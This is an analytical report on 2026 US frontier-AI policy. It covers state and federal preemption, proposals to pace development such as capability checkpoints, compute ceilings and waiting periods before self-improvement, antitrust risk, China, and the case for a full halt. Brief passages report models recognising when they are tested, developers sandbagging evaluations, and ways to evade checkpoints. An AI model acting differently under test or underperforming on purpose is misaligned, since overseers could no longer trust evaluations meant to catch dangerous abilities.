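Technology companies would prefer a single national law. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules could drive smaller services out of some states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

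The complaint is fair when applied to AI law in general but weak when applied to frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds and define catastrophic risk in almost identical terms. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours satisfies all three. The states also allow a suitable federal reporting rule to replace their own, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits.

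Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both House members, circulated a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

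Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes helping someone build a cyber weapon (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The state laws are narrower on this point, counting a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

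In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan proposed turning the bill's limit on state laws into a floor, so that states could be stricter but not more lenient. Amodei also wants a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law Trump opposes would need considerable Republican support. As of early December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

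A federal minimum standard would let states pass stricter laws if the federal one were weak, but courts would have to decide which law was stricter, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) anticipates. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 24 hours but did not require audits, a developer could argue that the federal law was stricter than Illinois's. Illinois could answer that its own law was stricter because it required audits.

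## Proposals to limit the pace of development

A developer can obey every law described so far and still lose its lead to a faster rival. A limit on pace would bind all frontier developers at once, so none would fall behind by slowing down. In Gan's model, labs accept much longer delays under a common rule than when they race. The model leaves out the practical problems of deciding what to limit and detecting cheating.

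### Calls for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk founded an AI company the same year. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone. He compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

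Anthropic raised the idea again in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. According to Scientific American, the company suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic thought the other leading laboratories would have to take part. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because a rival would always refuse. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to help design the verification that a credible slowdown would need.

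The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, count more than 1,300 signatories from every US frontier company. Both work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and favour preparations that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

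Critics accused the signatories of regulatory capture and of naivety about China, according to The AI Daily Brief. They also asked why people in the industry wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. An engineer who signed could answer that a company falls behind if it stops alone. The answer is less convincing from Amodei, who also signed, because he can decide how fast his own company develops AI.

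Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then adopting common safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress" among companies in democracies, and finally trying to reach agreement with China. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay the same day, and Hassabis soon afterwards. Although he endorsed it, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that only withheld capabilities from the public could still use its best model to build the next one.

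Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive gives less protection to people who aren't customers.

President Trump refused outright to limit the pace of development and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Later that month he signed the White House Accord, which sets no such limit. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) welcomed the accord as a victory for open competition over a slowdown that would have protected the two leading companies.

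On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for a law with five parts. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help improve its successor, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. The law would let authorities block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

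### Checkpoints for dangerous abilities

Under a checkpoint rule, a developer that finds a specified ability in a model must meet certain safety standards before going further. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws without help at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to obtain specified alignment certificates before developing or deploying it further.

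Amodei prefers this kind of checkpoint to a cap on computing power. He wants a qualified agency, such as the US government's centre for testing AI, to set the thresholds, and suggests none himself. A checkpoint has the advantage of not slowing harmless progress, because a developer whose safety work kept up with its models would never have to stop.

The rule requires one test to detect the dangerous ability and another to show that the safeguards are good enough. Suppose the first test detects 80% of the models that have crossed the threshold, and the second wrongly passes 30% of the unsafe models it checks. The first test then misses 20% of unsafe models and the second passes another 24%, so 44% get through. Both tests could be less reliable for models that recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did.

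A developer could also cheat by training a model to do badly on the test, by stopping training just below the threshold and then giving the model better tools, or by dividing a dangerous task between two models that each pass. An evaluator inside the company might notice, but only if the rule covered tools and combinations of models as well as single models.

On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier well enough to pace it, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". The blogger thezvi points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, but nothing guarantees that a bad result will stop a release. Amodei proposes letting regulators block a model, so a bad result could stop its release if the regulator trusted the test.

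### Ceilings on computing power

A ceiling on training compute would be easier to check than a limit that depended on deciding whether a model was dangerous, because chips are physical objects, large data centres use a lot of electricity, and cloud companies keep records of what they rent out. In September Amodei mentioned training compute as one of several things companies might agree to limit.

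A ceiling on training compute limits only one ingredient of capability. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. After two years, a company limited to 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ at the start. The regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold capability steady, and each reduction would bring more small companies and universities under the rule.

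Companies can also make a model more capable by letting it reason longer before it answers. This uses compute after training, so a limit on training runs would not cover it. They could also train a model just below the limit and later use it as the starting point for another run. A rule could count all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors, but inspectors would then need years of accurate records. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

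*How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, suggests four options. In the first and simplest, the government would order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. It could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models. This would leave no compute for secretly training a successor. A company could still disguise an experiment as a customer's request, so inspectors would have to check who the customers were.

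### A waiting period before self-improvement

Amodei's most specific proposal is a delay of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build later frontier models. This would give human researchers time to study each new model before it influenced the next. An agency could extend the delay, and the company could use the model for safety work during it. Amodei thinks AI may be able to build its successor without people "in the near future", though he does not think it can yet.

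Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts when training ends, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it.

Suppose each new model takes 60 days to build, and work on it cannot start until the previous model is available to help. If work on the first model starts on day 0, a year looks like this.

| Wait after each model | Days on which a model is finished | Models in the year |
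|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 120, 180, 240, 300, 360 | 6 |
| 14 days | 60, 134, 208, 282, 356 | 5 |
| 60 days | 60, 180, 300 | 3 |
| 90 days | 60, 210, 360 | 3 |

A 60-day wait halves the number of models, while Anthropic's 14 days removes only one.

The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could start on the next model with help from an older one. If the older model made the work take twice as long, they would do half of it during the 60-day wait and the rest in the next 30 days. A new model would then appear every 90 days, or four times a year. If the older model were only 10% slower, the wait would add less than a week to each generation. The rule therefore slows companies most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

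A 60-day wait before each model could build its successor would limit runaway progress. Even if a model were able to build its successor in a day, a chain of models, each building the next, could grow by only about six models a year instead of 365.

Cheating would be fairly easy without an evaluator inside the company. A company could pass off other research as safety work, because asking a new model to find faults in a training program for safety reasons may also make the program faster. It could also avoid the rule by releasing a series of slightly better models, none "much more capable" than the last, or by using a model before declaring its training finished. An embedded evaluator could check for all three in the company's records of who used which model and for what, but outsiders have no comparable way to check.

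### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

Companies that agreed to slow AI development might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits unreasonable agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could put an agreement to slow AI development in the first group, where a good safety reason would probably not save it. A court would view an agreement to fund safety research together very differently if each company still set its own development schedule.

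Antitrust specialists disagree about how serious the legal risk is. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have made their position harder to defend by asking for less output when they could have asked for common safety procedures. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful.

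Government officials have been unsympathetic. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thought "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the current head of the antitrust division and one of his predecessors both think existing law allows genuine cooperation on safety.

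Officials' assurances may not cover agreements on pacing. Officials offer the government's 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks as a model, but Mondaq notes that the policy concerns technical threats and does not settle whether rivals may agree on the speed of development or the timing of releases. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

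AI companies nevertheless kept seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about one. Altman, however, had written in September that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, starting with the July letter, and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that development should slow for safety's sake but object to private companies arranging it. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praised the same essay, but this is weak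 evidence of an agreement, especially since one of them predicted that research would not slow.

A law setting the pace would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies that obey a statute have not made a private agreement. The American Conservative quotes Amodei's view that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective method. The magazine still calls the result a cartel, because newcomers would struggle to afford to comply.

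Whether limiting the pace of AI development would protect Anthropic depends on the rule. If every company had to improve at the same slow rate, the leaders would keep their lead, which is the concern raised in Townhall. A checkpoint that applied only to the most capable models would hold back the leaders first and let others catch up. A waiting period would also set back the companies whose models help most with research more than it would others. The charge of self-interest is therefore stronger against an equal speed limit or expensive paperwork than against a checkpoint for the most capable models.

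Common standards can also become an excuse for doing too little. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined car makers about a billion dollars because, after cooperating on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a minimum level of safety might be tempted to do the same.

### Whether China would catch up

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. Chinese models are about seven months behind. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies seem to recover about half of that lead through distillation (training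 a model on another model's outputs). They also benefit from waiting, because training data and proven techniques get cheaper.

Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese companies, then work at half speed for a year and so make six months of progress at the old pace. If Chinese companies kept up their full speed, they would make 12 months of progress and reduce the gap to one month. If they made only nine months of progress because they had fewer new American models to copy, the gap would be four months.

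ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Its estimate of how much China gains from copying is based on little evidence. Chinese developers would also keep copying after a slowdown began, until they had learned what they could from existing models. The argument is therefore good support for a pause of a few months but not for one of several years.

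Amodei wants to use export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres to protect the American lead during a slowdown, which makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers". China Daily compared it to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Both newspapers represent an interested party, but their suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei openly wants to slow China and widen the American lead. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had made a similar criticism of an essay he published in June.

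The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that helps explain the disagreement. In one version of the race, both countries would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will not. In another, the country that is behind sees the leader's pause as a chance to overtake it. Amodei's export controls make sense as a response to the second version. But in the model, the country that is behind stops trying to overtake the leader when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and cutting its chip supply does not change that view. If this is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing could do more to bring about an agreement than further chip restrictions, although restrictions would still slow China if there were no agreement.

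Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and he cites the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because neither side could reliably detect them from a distance.

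Inspectors on the ground could see more. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Inspectors of AI development would need more access than this, because they would have to see what the chips were computing. Governments and companies would regard that as a threat to their secrets. A limit on the number of chips at a site would be easier to verify than a waiting period.

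Official contacts between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei has welcomed the reporting channel. It could help each country avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI.

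### What companies would do with the time

A slowdown is worthwhile only if someone uses the extra time to reduce the danger. Amodei thinks such work has become possible since 2023, because researchers can now directly study how models deceive, cheat and attack computers. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants the public to have time to debate how to use the technology.

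His strongest evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI both found security faults while they held back training in the autumn. Both companies knew what kinds of fault to look for. Extra time is less certain to help with alignment, because nobody can say how many months of research would make a superintelligent system safe, or whether research on present models would apply to much stronger ones.

Companies could also waste the time a limit provides. If a rule stopped them training larger models but left their staff and chips free, they might use the time to prepare the next run and catch up as soon as the limit ended. A regulator could reduce this risk by lifting the limit when developers met stated safety conditions, instead of on a fixed date. That would give companies a commercial reason to do the safety work, but the regulator would have to rely more on tests that nobody yet fully trusts.

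### The case for a full halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Its researchers think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. If they are right, slowing development would only postpone the disaster, unless the delay gave someone enough time to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

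A halt is also easier to enforce than a limit on the pace of development. If all very large training runs are illegal, inspectors only have to find one to establish a violation. When some runs are legal, they also have to find out what each one is for and whether its developer has waited long enough.

MIRI accepts that its proposed agreement has serious drawbacks. People would go without some of the benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, secrets might leak through inspections, and investors would lose money. The agreement could also give governments powers that an authoritarian leader might abuse. MIRI thinks the danger of a race to superintelligence is worse than all of these.

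Halting frontier AI development need not take existing AI away from anyone. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that businesses and scientists are far from finding all the uses for today's models.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. The first reason doesn't apply to a pause that China also observes, and thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. His real disagreement with MIRI is over the third reason. Amodei asserts in the essay that AI can be built safely, but his case would be stronger if he described the evidence that would make him stop.

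### The case against any slowdown

Opponents of a slowdown argue that similar warnings have proved wrong before. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, because it feared people would use the model for fake news and spam. GPT-2 did no great harm and now looks primitive. The article calls on those who warn of catastrophe to name the decisions that endangered people and the safeguards that would have helped.

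This is a fair demand, and after the summer of 2026 critics of the companies can partly meet it. They can point to the decision to let a test continue in the Hugging Face incident, and to the monitors that OpenAI did not use. These examples support better safeguards more directly than they support a slowdown, since OpenAI could have used its monitors without slowing the training of its models. The case for limiting pace depends on the further claim that new dangers will appear faster than companies can find and fix them.

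The Blaze also warns that an international body could bring in foreign restrictions on what AI systems may say. A treaty limited to training compute or waiting periods would give such a body little reason to regulate speech, but a broad treaty on "safe" AI might give it one.

The most serious drawback of a slowdown is that people would wait longer for medicines and other benefits. The guests on *ModelTalk* discussed how an 18-month pause would affect cancer cures. Suppose more advanced AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and the pause delayed this by the full 18 months. Then 15 million people who might have lived would die. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.18 percentage points, or about one in 550.

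On these figures, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does, should support the pause if they believe it would remove at least about a fiftieth of that risk. If the risk is only one in 10,000, even removing all of it would not justify the pause.

Both the harm a pause would do and the risk it would remove are uncertain. The figure of 15 million is probably too high for a pause at the frontier, because scientists could keep using existing models, and new medicines would still need years of trials. But the pause might reduce the risk by less than its supporters hope, or even increase it if a less careful developer outside the agreement took the lead. A short, verified wait before self-improvement would do far less harm than an 18-month halt, so it would need to remove much less risk to be worthwhile.
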